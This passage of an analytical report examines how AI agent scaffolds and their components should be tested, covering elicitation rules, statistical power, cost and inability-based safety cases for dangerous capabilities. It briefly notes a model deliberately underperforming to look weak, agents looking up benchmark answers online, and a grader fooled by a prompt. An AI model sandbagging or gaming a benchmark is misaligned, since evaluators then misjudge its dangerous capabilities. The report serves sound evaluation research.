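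- "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario";
- "match the expected use context", for example with equivalent scaffolding or tool access.

Under the second standard, a developer who plans to sell a model inside a coding agent should test it with an equivalent scaffold. The first standard can require a stronger scaffold, because a capable attacker may build a better one than the one on sale. Neither standard includes a method for demonstrating a match. The code defines "state of the art" as going beyond accepted best practice, so a developer would presumably have to compare its scaffold with the strongest alternatives, much as METR did.

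Appendix 3.4 requires evaluation teams to have enough computation for long runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that could lead to "artificially lowered capability estimates". The code describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. These requirements address faults like the one METR found in its scoring code, which a hurried evaluator could mistake for a limit of the model.

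The code's glossary comes closer to ablation. Evaluations must have internal validity, which developers may demonstrate by "controlling for confounding variables" and "varying individual parts of model evaluations", such as the strength of prompts. Varying individual parts could include ablations, but it is one of many methods the glossary lists, and a developer could instead rely on large samples and detailed transcript reviews. Another provision requires signatories to document how software components "build or feed into each other" when a model becomes part of a larger system, but it doesn't require them to measure what each component contributes.

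### Developers' own rules

Anthropic's rules on elicitation have become less specific over time. The first version of its policy, from 2023, included figures such as using 1% of compute for elicitation, but Anthropic replaced these with more general requirements in 2024. That year it also admitted that some evaluations had lacked "basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting", according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Best-of-N means sampling several answers and keeping the best. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low, but began tracking such gaps systematically.

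Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still explicitly required the company to demonstrate that "researchers cannot elicit sufficiently useful results from the model on the relevant tasks" before concluding that a model was below a dangerous level. The researchers had to work on versions without the safety training that might hide an ability, and to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, further training and expert prompting. A separate criterion required a check that results were "attributable to the model's capabilities rather than issues with the test design". That criterion did not require evaluators to determine how much each part of a scaffold contributed.

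Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, contains no rule on elicitation, and the word appears only in the record of past changes. Anthropic now promises to "put significant effort into investigating" the case for risk, for example with capability evaluations, and to publish regular reports on the evidence. Outside experts review some of these reports and comment on their reasoning. Anthropic may well still follow its earlier practices, and a reviewer could object to a weak scaffold, but the policy no longer sets a standard for the scaffold.

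OpenAI regards "any one-time capability elicitation in a frontier model" as a lower bound on what the model can do, according to a rule quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. This fits the evidence from scaffolds, since a better scaffold may appear after the test. The rule comes from the April 2025 version of the framework. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising it.

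A capability claim can include the scaffold, as OpenAI's September finding about its Astra model does. *Path to Astra* announced that the model meets the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity because, "with the right tools and access", it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. To establish this, OpenAI needed a combination of model and tools that works, but did not need to measure how much each contributed.

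The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) used Appendix 3.2 as the standard for assessing eight developers, including Google DeepMind. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it noted flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and scores over five attempts in some tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Both are evidence of effort on the system as a whole. They show outside readers that the model had extra computation, but not how much that computation, or any part of the scaffold, raised the score.

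None of the elicitation rules quoted here requires evidence about individual parts of a scaffold. This is defensible if the aim is only to find the highest score a model can reach, because an evaluator can do that without knowing why a scaffold works. It doesn't settle whether that score can support an inability argument. But the missing evidence matters more when evaluators reuse a scaffold on a new model. METR's preliminary results favoured ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5, so an evaluator who chose the better scaffold for one model and reused it on the other would probably have underestimated the second model. Knowing which part of Triframe helps GPT-5 would help evaluators predict whether the next model needs it.

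## What evidence each kind of claim needs

In most of the cases so far, one more experiment would have done much to show what a single component does. The table lists the credited component, a control that tests whether it deserved that credit, and the confound. "Missing" marks a control that nobody has reported.

| Component credited | Control | Confound |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent's interface | Shell-only agent with the same demonstration | The demonstration |
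| Think tool | The optimized prompt without the tool (missing) | The prompt's advice and examples |
| YouRA's separate controller | Claude as a separate controller (missing) | A second model |
| HRM's two modules | Ordinary transformer in the same loop | The outer loop |
| Written reasoning | Filler as long as the reasoning (the 2022 dots were much shorter) | Extra computation |
| Reflexion's notes on failed code | Retries with the same tests | Extra attempts |
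| Debate | Vote on the debaters' first answers | Several answers instead of one |
| Tool use in Liu's agents | Submission command in every scaffold (missing) | Being able to submit an answer |
| Planning scaffolds in Starace's study | ReAct loop with the same tools (missing) | A different set of tools |
| Demonstrations for τ-bench | Demonstrations from outside the test set (missing) | Test examples in the file |
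| Self-evolving clinical manual | New patients | Tuning on the patients used for scoring |

The cost of a control varies widely. A control for a prompt is just another piece of text, so Lauziere and colleagues could test 8,192 of them. Running agents costs more. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or $1.84 each. Zhang and colleagues spent $215.79 on the 1,800 attempts in their grid of three models and three scaffolds, or 12 cents each. One run of GPT-6 Astra through ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort cost over $17,000, and most variants of HRM required training a new network.

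Cost doesn't explain most of the missing controls, though. Anthropic ran about 1,000 conversations to test its four published airline configurations, and testing the missing one would have added 250. For YouRA, the missing controller test would have added 30 research projects to the 150 already run.

### A graded standard

The standard below is drawn from these cases and is not a published rule. Each claim also needs the evidence in the rows above it, but a developer who claims that a whole scaffold helps in general, without crediting any one part, can skip the two middle rows.

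| Claim | Additional evidence |
|---|---|
| The system improved | Repeated runs of the old and new systems on the same tasks |
| This component matters here | Removal or replacement of the component, at matched computation |
| This component is the cause | The other combinations of whatever changed together, and an inert control |
| It helps in general | Held-out tasks and several models |

To show that **the system improved**, developers need repeated runs, because a single comparison can easily favour the wrong system. In the flight-delay experiments, the weaker of two pairings came out ahead at least 28% of the time even with three runs each. Small changes in setup add to the problem. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that one model's average score on 198 science questions ranged from 74% to 80% when the group varied the prompt and temperature, though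 chance could explain that range.

Developers also have to decide in advance how to count attempts that crash. Starace completed 5,907 of 6,255 planned attempts, and one gap between scaffolds doubled when the analysis left out attempts that hit a software fault. Starace's program reran attempts that crashed but never those that produced a wrong answer. Without such a rule, a developer could rerun a favoured scaffold's failures until that scaffold scored higher than the others.

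To show that **a component matters in the setting tested**, the experimenter removes it, or replaces it if the agent can't run without it, and lets the reduced agent use the computation this saves. Reusing the computation is necessary because simple retries did about as well as Reflexion, and a plain vote beat debate.

It is sometimes unclear what the reduced agent should be. Zhang and colleagues tested tools for translating theorems into Lean. For the agent without tools, they had the model answer once, reasoning that a loop with no tools amounts to ordinary text generation. But a model can revise its answer in a loop even without tools, so a fairer baseline would allow about as many revisions as the agent with the compiler made.

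**This component is the cause.** A component can raise the score for a different reason than its developers believe. YouRA's controller, for example, may help only because it brings in a second model. When two things changed together, as Anthropic's think tool and prompt did, separating their effects requires testing the agent with neither change, with each alone, and with both.

Inert controls test whether a gain came from something else the component adds, such as extra text. Matching the amount of computation can't replace these controls. In the debate among agents with partial evidence, for example, messages from unrelated cases helped more than real ones.

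Some components have no sensible version that does nothing. A file editor that can't edit is a broken tool, so a simpler editor makes a better comparison.

A claim that a component **helps in general** needs results on held-out tasks, so that the component doesn't get credit for knowledge of the test. Ho and colleagues found that an early version of their memory cheat sheet contained file names from 13 of the 17 tasks they used to compare components. They then added a program that scans for such leaks and rejects them.

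The final test used ten harder tasks set aside for it, and the best version raised the similarity score on them from 0.720 to 0.789. Two tasks account for the whole gain. Their scores rose by 0.406 and 0.284, which adds 0.069 to the ten-task average, so the other eight made no net difference. The result is decent evidence that the added components can prevent an occasional severe failure, but ten tasks are too few to show how often they would do so on other tasks. It also doesn't show how much each component contributed, because every scaffold in the final test except the bare agent included the validator.

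Several models are necessary because an effect can change sign from one model to another, as retrieval's did. Each model also needs repeated runs, but Liu repeated them for only one of five models. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a scaffold with only tools beat one with all five components by 0.015, which is less than a single scaffold's score typically varied between seeds in the repeated runs. Choosing models from different developers also helps, because the same change of planning scaffold hurt Claude Haiku 4.5 and helped Gemini. Testing more models can't prove that a component always helps, so developers should name the models they tested.

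### What the experiments cost

Suppose a scaffold has five components, and a developer runs each version on 100 tasks three times, at $1 per run. Testing each version then costs $300.

| Design | Versions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One component: full scaffold, removal, inert control, simple baseline with equal computation | 4 | $1,200 |
| Removing each of the five in turn | 6 | $1,800 |
| Half of all combinations | 16 | $4,800 |
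| All combinations | 32 | $9,600 |

The half fraction gives more precision per dollar than removing components one at a time. Each main effect compares 2,400 runs that include the component with 2,400 that don't, whereas removing one component compares 300 with 300. Random variation between runs therefore adds only about a third as much error (1/√8) to a main effect. Removing components one at a time would cost $14,400 to reach the same precision. But the extra runs use the same 100 tasks, so they don't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

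With five components, testing a well-chosen half of the combinations mixes each main effect only with the interaction among the other four components, and each pair's interaction only with the interaction among the other three. Testing half the combinations of four components is less informative, because it mixes the interactions of different pairs with each other. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) is a good model for reporting such a design. It describes a test of GPT-6 Luna that varied three features of a task and the form of the feedback, with two attempts at each of eight of the 16 possible combinations. It lists the effects that the design can't separate and states that 16 attempts are too few to estimate the uncertainty reliably.

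### How many tasks

The number of tasks depends on how often two scaffolds get different results on the same task. Let d be the share of tasks that exactly one of them solves, and δ the true difference between their scores. Count a task as +1 if only the new scaffold solves it, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. These values have a mean of δ and a variance of d − δ². For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tasks is

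- n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

If a fifth of the tasks change outcome and the true difference is 5 points, n = 7.85 × (0.20 − 0.0025) / 0.0025, or about 620 tasks. The table gives approximate values for other cases, assuming one run per task.

| Tasks that change outcome | 2-point difference | 5-point difference | 10-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,950 | 310 | 70 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 620 | 150 |
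| 30% | 5,880 | 930 | 230 |

Even SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks, has fewer than the 620 needed. If a fifth of 100 tasks change outcome, the smallest difference a developer can reliably detect is about 12 points. Running each task three times reduces this to between 7 and 12 points, depending on how many of the changes are random variation between runs. The $1,800 ablation would therefore probably detect a 15-point effect and miss a 5-point one at least half the time. When more tasks are available, running 300 tasks once is a better use of the same money than running 100 tasks three times, because new tasks reduce the noise from variation between tasks as well as between runs.

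Claims about several components need more tasks. Correcting for five tests by the simplest method, which divides the significance level by five, raises the number of tasks needed from 620 to about 920. Detecting a 5-point interaction takes about 1,250 tasks if the two effects being compared vary independently.

Some published gains are smaller than this. Zhang and colleagues cite a search subagent called WarpGrep, which raised scores on SWE-bench Pro by 2.1 to 2.2 points when added to an otherwise identical scaffold, and reversed the ranking of two models. To detect a 2.1-point gain with one model, a developer would need about 1,800 tasks if a tenth of them changed outcome and 3,600 if a fifth did. Chance is a less likely explanation because several models gained by similar amounts, but the reversal is fragile because it depends on only 2 points.

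An analyst can learn more from a factorial design by fitting one statistical model to all the results. A report from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends generalised linear mixed models, a kind of regression that can account for some questions being harder than others. On data from 22 language models, this kind of regression often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

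### Published proposals

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt argued that researchers often fail to identify the sources of their gains. More recent proposals for testing agents address parts of this problem.

Zhang and colleagues want every benchmark result to come with a Harness Card, a form that describes the scaffold in seven layers: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. The fields include time and step limits, the list of tools, the rule for shortening the history, the retry policy and how malformed output is handled. With these cards, readers would have quickly seen that Starace's scaffolds had unequal tools.

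Comparing two cards can show which settings differ, but only an experiment can narrow down which of them caused a difference in scores. Zhang and colleagues also hope that a reader could locate the cause by comparing the cards. In the full specification of their own scaffolds, however, about 15 settings change between the minimal version and the improved one, from the cap on context to the handling of empty solutions, and any of these could have contributed to the gain.

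The minimum experiment is a two-by-two grid that runs two models in each of two scaffolds, with the same tasks, grading and stopping rules throughout. At $300 per cell, this costs $1,200. If the scaffolds differ in only one component, the grid measures that component's effect on two models, which is a start towards a general claim. If they differ in 15 settings, the grid supports claims only about the scaffolds as wholes.

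*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in 2025 for judging benchmarks rather than scaffolds. The checklist's reporting items cover statistical significance and suitable baselines. None of the ten benchmarks its developers assessed met all of these items.

All four grades of claim also depend on the score measuring real success. One of the checklist's examples of a score that might not is from CVE-Bench, a set of attacks on web applications. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause and learns its contents from the delay. The grading program looked for the command SLEEP in the database's log without checking that the database had carried it out. A prompt that recommended SLEEP could therefore raise the score without a single working attack. The prompt would also beat an inert control and work on held-out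 tasks and with several models, as long as the same program did the grading. To find faults like this, someone has to read a sample of the attempts graded as successful.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and not generalising beyond what a benchmark covers. It also identifies internet access as a consequential choice, because an agent may find the answers online. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. An ablation of the search tool would count those answers as part of the tool's benefit.

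Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". A paired analysis needs item-level results, so publishing them would let outsiders check many ablations. The Princeton researchers want the guide to also require several runs per task and tests with reworded prompts and altered environments. They ran each task five times in their own study of 14 models.

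*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. It recommends calculating in advance how many test items are needed, and calls preregistration best practice. It also advises evaluators to build their tests from interchangeable modules, which would make it easier to switch parts off.

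These proposals cover most of the evidence that a system improved. The two-by-two grid and the Network's separate tuning and evaluation sets cover some of the evidence that a gain is general. The proposals leave a gap in the evidence that a particular part caused the gain, since none of them requires an inert control or, when several changes were introduced together, tests of the missing combinations.

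### Objections

A full ablation can be too expensive because each added component doubles the number of combinations to test. Testing all 32 versions of a five-part scaffold with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 would cost over $550,000 at the price of the model's cheaper maximum-effort run. The graded standard requires only the combinations that bear on the claim. For a claim about a tool and its prompt, that means testing four scaffolds and an inert control. A developer who can't afford even that can still report the whole system's gain without attributing it to a particular part. Running the ablation on a cheaper model is risky because component effects differ greatly between models.

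The results also go out of date, as Anthropic's advice on the think tool did within months. This is a good argument against spending $9,600 on a precise measurement that the next model will make obsolete, but a weaker one against the cheaper tests, since repeating the removal test for one component on a new model costs $600 at the prices above. Untested beliefs about a component go out of date just as quickly, and people are less likely to notice. Findings about confounds also tend to last longer than effect sizes. The finding that HRM's gain came mostly from its loop remained useful after better networks replaced HRM, because those networks kept the loop.

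People who only need a working system can ignore most of this, as long as they compare agents in repeated runs on tasks like their own. Developers have more reason to care, because every component costs money to run and maintain, and some lower the score. Zhang and colleagues cite an agent at the web company Vercel whose success rate rose from 80% to 100% after its developers cut its tools from 15 to two.

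For decisions like Vercel's, removing a component and comparing the scores is enough, and an inert control would add little. But the developer needs enough tasks to be sure that any loss is small. If 20 of 100 tasks change outcome and the two versions tie, the 95% interval for the difference in scores still extends almost 9 points in each direction. A team that removed several components because of such ties could make its agent much worse without seeing the decline in any single test.

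## What component credit means for capability thresholds

An ablation, which measures how the score changes when a component is removed, is enough for a developer deciding whether to drop a tool. It is much less help to a developer arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous, because that claim also covers scaffolds that other people might build later, and an ablation can test only components that already exist.

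### The inability argument

Developers can present such claims in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition from safety engineering that describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers begin one when development starts and keep it up to date until the system goes out of service.

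The simplest kind of safety case for AI is an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a version in which the developer argues that the system couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried, and gives evidence that it crosses none of several capability red lines. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a template for inability arguments about cyberattacks. The developer describes a threat, such as a technical non-expert who uses the model to work at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. It then chooses test tasks that need the same skills, estimates what score would match an apprentice's level, and shows that the model scores lower. It must also argue that the evaluators drew out as much of the model's ability as the threat requires.

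The core of the argument is three premises and a conclusion:

- Score: with scaffold S, the model scores below a threshold T.
- Headroom: in the period that the safety case covers, no relevant actor will build a scaffold good enough to bring the score up to T.
- Relevance: a model that scores below T on these tasks lacks the dangerous ability in practice.
- Conclusion: the model is below the dangerous level for that period.

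Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities to such claims instead of treating them as true. If each of three premises has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 30%, so the whole argument may be only 70% reliable.

The score premise needs a stated budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench, a set of security challenges, climbs steadily as agents spend more, so whether a model crosses a threshold could depend on the budget. The relevance premise needs evidence from outside the benchmark, such as the scores of people with known skills. That premise can also fail if attackers combine two models that cover each other's weaknesses. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, points out this risk for tests of one model at a time.

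### When a test bounds what other people can do

The headroom premise is about scaffolds that may not exist yet. Evaluators can't test those, so they use their own team as a stand-in for an attacker. If the team has at least as much skill, time and access as a likely attacker, its best score is a reasonable estimate of the most the attacker could achieve. The team needn't be better than every developer in the world, because when someone publishes a better scaffold that attackers could use, the team can repeat the test with it.

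Retesting a model works only if the developer can still act on the new result. A company that runs the model on its own servers can restrict access, but one that has released the weights can't take them back, so its safety case has to allow for years of improvement from the start.

The effort the template calls for depends on the threat. If the threat is sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep revising prompts, scaffolds and further training until the agent stops failing for avoidable reasons and more work brings little gain. Evaluators should also watch public leaderboards for better methods. One of the template's defeaters, or ways the argument could fail, is that some actors have reasons to keep their improvements secret. To address this, the template proposes setting the threshold conservatively.

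Diminishing returns from scaffold changes are limited evidence that a model is near its limit, because the team may have run out of ideas. In the invented coding agent example, an evaluator who discarded self-review early would have missed the agent's best score. A model that deliberately underperforms could also make every scaffold look equally weak.

Anthropic put a time limit on the claim in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a staff survey covered whether the model had less than a 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, given "modest scaffolding or tooling improvements". METR expected Anthropic to correct the report to clarify that one respondent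 had never directly answered this question.

Anthropic ran a similar survey for Claude Mythos Preview, reported in the model's *System Card* (2026) and quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. Of 18 participants, one thought the model was already a drop-in replacement, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of work on the scaffold. Anthropic suspected that clarifying the question would lower these numbers. The commentator Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, objected that the results need to rule out the model having the ability, and that being consistent with inability is not enough. Opinions about future scaffolds can hardly meet that standard, but they address the headroom premise, which a benchmark score from a single scaffold doesn't.

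### How much better scaffolds have done

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their simple scaffold, which had a shell, a Python tool and a file editor. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%, so a safety case based on the simple scaffold would have needed a margin of about 29 points. Pimpale and colleagues explain that top scaffolds typically use more computation and build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding a bug and writing a test. The gap therefore can't be credited to any one component, and part of it may not carry over to other tasks.

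For Cybench, they forecast a smaller gap, with simple scaffolds scoring 55% and highly developed ones 66% in January 2026. They think the gap is smaller because people had put far less effort into improving Cybench scores. If so, a small gap on a test of dangerous abilities may only mean that few people have tried to raise scores on that test.

METR (2024) ran an earlier experiment to help decide how large a safety margin should be. On 195 tasks, OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 raised the score by 26 points, to 30%. METR then added tools, better prompts and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions, and the score rose to 38%. METR took this as tentative evidence that large further gains are hard to get once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent.

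The 8-point gain was not statistically significant, but a safety margin has to cover the largest plausible gain. Each score had a margin of error of about 6 points. Assuming the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for the gain is about zero to 16 points, so a developer relying on this experiment should allow for 16. A 16-point margin would still have been too small for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, or for Claude Opus 4.7 on GAIA, where Starace found a gap of up to 28 points.

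Small budgets can also produce large gains. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how far an agent built on an open 32-billion-parameter model could improve without help from people or stronger models. The agent had eight hours on one advanced graphics processor, which cost less than $36. Its success rate on 36 held-out tasks from a contest for high-school students rose from 58% to over 81%.

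The 58% is for single attempts, while the improved figure can include repeated attempts, so the gain isn't all from a better agent. This matters for explaining the gain, but less for an inability argument when a real attacker could also retry. Wei and colleagues therefore treat situations with and without retries separately. They recommend that evaluators add attempts and steps until the score levels off, and that they show it has.

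### What removing components leaves out

The headroom premise covers scaffolds with components that the tested one lacks, and removing components from the tested scaffold can't establish an upper limit on their scores. Suppose an evaluator removes each of an agent's five components in turn and every removal lowers the score. This shows that each component helps when the other four are present, but adding a sixth could still raise the score by 20 points.

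A small drop in score after removing a component also doesn't show that little room for improvement remains. If removing memory lowers the score by only 1 point, the model may not need memory, or this version of memory may be poor and a better one might help a lot.

Reading failed attempts can give better clues about what a scaffold is missing than removing its existing parts. In Anthropic's Project Vend, a Claude model ran a small business and made many mistakes. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* quotes Anthropic's judgement that many of them were very likely due to missing scaffolding, such as more careful prompts and easier-to-use business tools. Testing this prediction would mean building those tools, but removing existing parts could not have identified these specific additions that might raise the model's performance.

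Removing a component can still reveal under-elicitation when that component lowers the score. On Liu's school maths problems, an evaluator who tested only the scaffold with all five components would have underestimated the small Llama model by 19 points. Chance may explain part of that gap, but the best scaffold's score would still have been a better starting point for a safety margin than the full scaffold's.

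### Adding up separate gains

A developer might estimate how close a better scaffold could bring a model to a capability threshold by adding up the gains from known improvements. Suppose a model scores 30 on a dangerous-capability test with a threshold of 55. One team publishes a memory component that raises the score by 10 points when added to the developer's scaffold, and another team publishes a planning component that does the same. The developer adds both gains to 30, gets 50, and concludes that the model would stay below the threshold with both components.

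If the two components have an interaction of 8 points, the model actually scores

- 30 + 10 + 10 + 8 = 58

which is above the threshold. Both published gains were correct, and the mistake was to assume that they add up. In SKF's bearing experiment, the same mistake would have predicted a life of 26 hours instead of the actual 107 or so.

A predicted score can be further off when there are more components, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of components. Adding up the contributions of five components worth 4 points each also gives a predicted score of 50. But five components form ten pairs, so an average interaction of 1 point per pair would bring the score to 60, even without interactions among three or more components.

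Components can also interact negatively, in which case adding up their separate gains overstates the combined gain and is too cautious. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed published improvements such as tools, prompts and agent scaffolds, and estimated how many times more training compute would have raised the score by the same amount. Most were worth more than a 5-fold increase and some more than a 20-fold one. Two independent 5-fold gains would multiply to 25-fold, but Davidson and colleagues suspected that combinations on the same task would usually fall well short of that. They had too little data to check, because few studies reported results for both single improvements and combinations.

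The evidence since then includes both positive and negative interactions. The gains from the compiler and the search tool for translating theorems overlapped heavily, and one scaffold change hurt Claude Haiku 4.5 but helped Gemini. A developer therefore can't assume that the sum of the components' separate gains is a safe upper limit or a good estimate.

The better method is to build the combined scaffold and test it. An 8-point interaction would be hard to detect with 100 tasks per scaffold, but the safety case needs only the combined scaffold's score, which is easier to measure precisely.

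For components that don't exist yet, a developer can base the margin on how much complete scaffolds raised earlier models' scores after release, since those gains already include interactions between components. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers leaving room for better techniques, treating results as valid only for a limited time, and estimating gains from earlier assessments when a new model is only slightly better. Using earlier models is less reliable when the new model has new kinds of ability. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often gain more from such improvements, so a margin based on an older model may be too small.

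The form of the margin matters as well as its size. According to Davidson and colleagues, in 2023 Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. This protects well against retries, since an agent that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 independent attempts. It protects less against a new tool that lets the model do tasks it could never do before, because its success rate on those tasks was zero.

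### "It was only the scaffold"

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a high score because a scaffold produced it. If a model scores 40 in a simple scaffold and 60 in an elaborate one, some people might wrongly conclude that its own ability is 40 and that it hasn't crossed a threshold of 50.

This reasoning fails when other people can get the scaffold or build one like it. A user with both the model and the scaffold has their combined capabilities, whichever part deserves the credit. Prompts and control loops are easy to copy, and Davidson and colleagues estimated that further training for such improvements typically costs less than 1% of the original training. Far more people can therefore improve a model than can train one. A company's private scaffold can also leak, as the software behind Claude Code did in March 2026, according to Gundlach and colleagues.

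The argument is somewhat convincing if the developer can withhold the component that matters, such as a private database, a specialised model or a tool that runs only on the company's servers. Gundlach and colleagues suggest making scaffolds depend on services available only inside AI labs or other legitimate organisations, so that a stolen copy would be less useful. They also point out that if a scaffold works well only with one model, a thief needs both.

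A safety case that relies on withholding a component c has to show that

- the highest score of any scaffold without c that a relevant actor could build is below T

An ordinary ablation can overstate how much protection a developer gets from withholding a component, because it leaves the rest of the scaffold frozen. Suppose the capability threshold is 50 and an agent scores 60 with a private search tool. Removing the tool from the frozen scaffold lowers the score to 42, but if someone then rewrites the prompts and adds a public search engine, the agent might score 52. To measure the protection, the developer has to retune the reduced scaffold and try substitutes for the missing part.

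An outsider may be able to replace a component that is hard to reproduce. METR's 2024 agent used a model trained on 8,947 human ratings to choose among proposed actions. An outsider would have had to collect those ratings again. METR's later Triframe scaffold instead has copies of the main model rate the proposals, so an outsider could try the same approach without collecting ratings. Nobody has published a test of how much the trained model adds over this substitute.

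Withholding a component also doesn't help when a threshold covers the developer's own use. A threshold for automating AI research partly covers work inside the company, where researchers have the private tools. The same model and scaffold could therefore be below a threshold for misuse by outsiders and above one for internal use.

### Decisions that depend on credit

Once a model reaches a threshold, knowing which part produced the dangerous performance helps the developer choose safeguards. If the model reaches the threshold only with one private tool, restricting that tool may be enough. If it does so in several ordinary scaffolds, the developer has to restrict the model itself, with safeguards that don't depend on keeping a scaffold secret. For example, Anthropic released one model in two forms in September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains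 that Fable, the general-use version, has additional safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks.

Developers can also use component evidence to decide when to test again. A fixed schedule can miss a sudden improvement, and testing after every new scaffold would be expensive. If ablations show that an agent's score depends heavily on its search tool, developers have good reason to retest when a much better search tool is released. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model can fail an assessment with today's tools and pass the same one with tools released later. Developers should still retest at intervals, because a new kind of component may matter even if no earlier ablation suggested it would.

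Crediting a scaffold for its share of a score helps forecasters separate progress in models from progress in scaffolds. Pimpale and colleagues fitted one forecast to 17 models in the same simple scaffold and another that also included the best public results. The first forecast reached 90% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2028, and the second reached it almost two years earlier, around March 2026. The first shows how models improve in a fixed scaffold. The second is closer to what people can do in practice, but its trend mixes the two kinds of progress because the scaffold changes between data points.

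The simple-scaffold forecast of 54% for January 2026 was too low. Gemini 3 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 74% in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a shell. mini-SWE-agent is even simpler than the scaffold used for the forecast, so the difference probably comes from the models. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method left out recent advances in using more computation at test time.

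Testing an old and a new model in both an old and a new scaffold helps show whether model or scaffold progress matters more. Suppose the old model scores 30 in the old scaffold and 40 in the new one, while the new model scores 45 in the old scaffold and 65 in the new one. The new model adds 15 points in the old scaffold, the new scaffold adds 10 with the old model, and the remaining 10 points come from their interaction. A forecaster who added the two separate gains to the original score would expect 55 instead of 65.

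### Component tests or stronger elicitation

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get days rather than weeks with a new model. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that limited access and time make evaluators more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

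This favours spending the effort on elicitation. An inability argument depends on the highest score that relevant people can reach, and most ablations test scaffolds that the evaluator already expects to be worse. At the earlier price of $300 per version, removing five components one at a time costs $1,500, which would also pay for running five other complete scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best result to measure maximum capability. Luck will somewhat inflate the best score, but overestimating capability is the cautious error in an inability argument.

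A reader commenting on *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* adds that a model's most capable version doesn't yet exist at release, because people keep building scaffolds for it. Searching for that version before release tests the headroom premise more directly than dividing credit among existing parts does.

Component evidence is also worth demanding because a high total can hide a component that lowers the score, as in Liu's maths results. A team that knows why its scaffold works is less likely to carry a harmful part over to the next model. Removing a component also takes little new engineering, whereas a better scaffold can take weeks to build. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon research. Trying five new scaffolds therefore probably costs well over $1,500.

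Removing components to measure their effects also helps evaluators find the maximum score if they do it early. While they are still tuning, each reduced scaffold is a candidate for the best one, and a removal that raises the score improves elicitation. Estimating each component's effect precisely, with inert controls and enough tasks to rank the components, adds much less to a claim about the maximum score.

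A reasonable rule is to put elicitation first and require evidence about individual components only when the safety case depends on it. A developer who claims only that the model stayed below the threshold in the best scaffolds anyone could find doesn't need to show how much each component contributed. A developer who says that withholding a tool keeps the model safe has to meet the standard for a causal claim about that tool and test the best available substitutes. A developer who sets a margin by adding up the gains from separate components should test the components together instead. If the developer can't finish either kind of work before release, the developer has to use a wider margin or apply the safeguards as though the model had reached the threshold.
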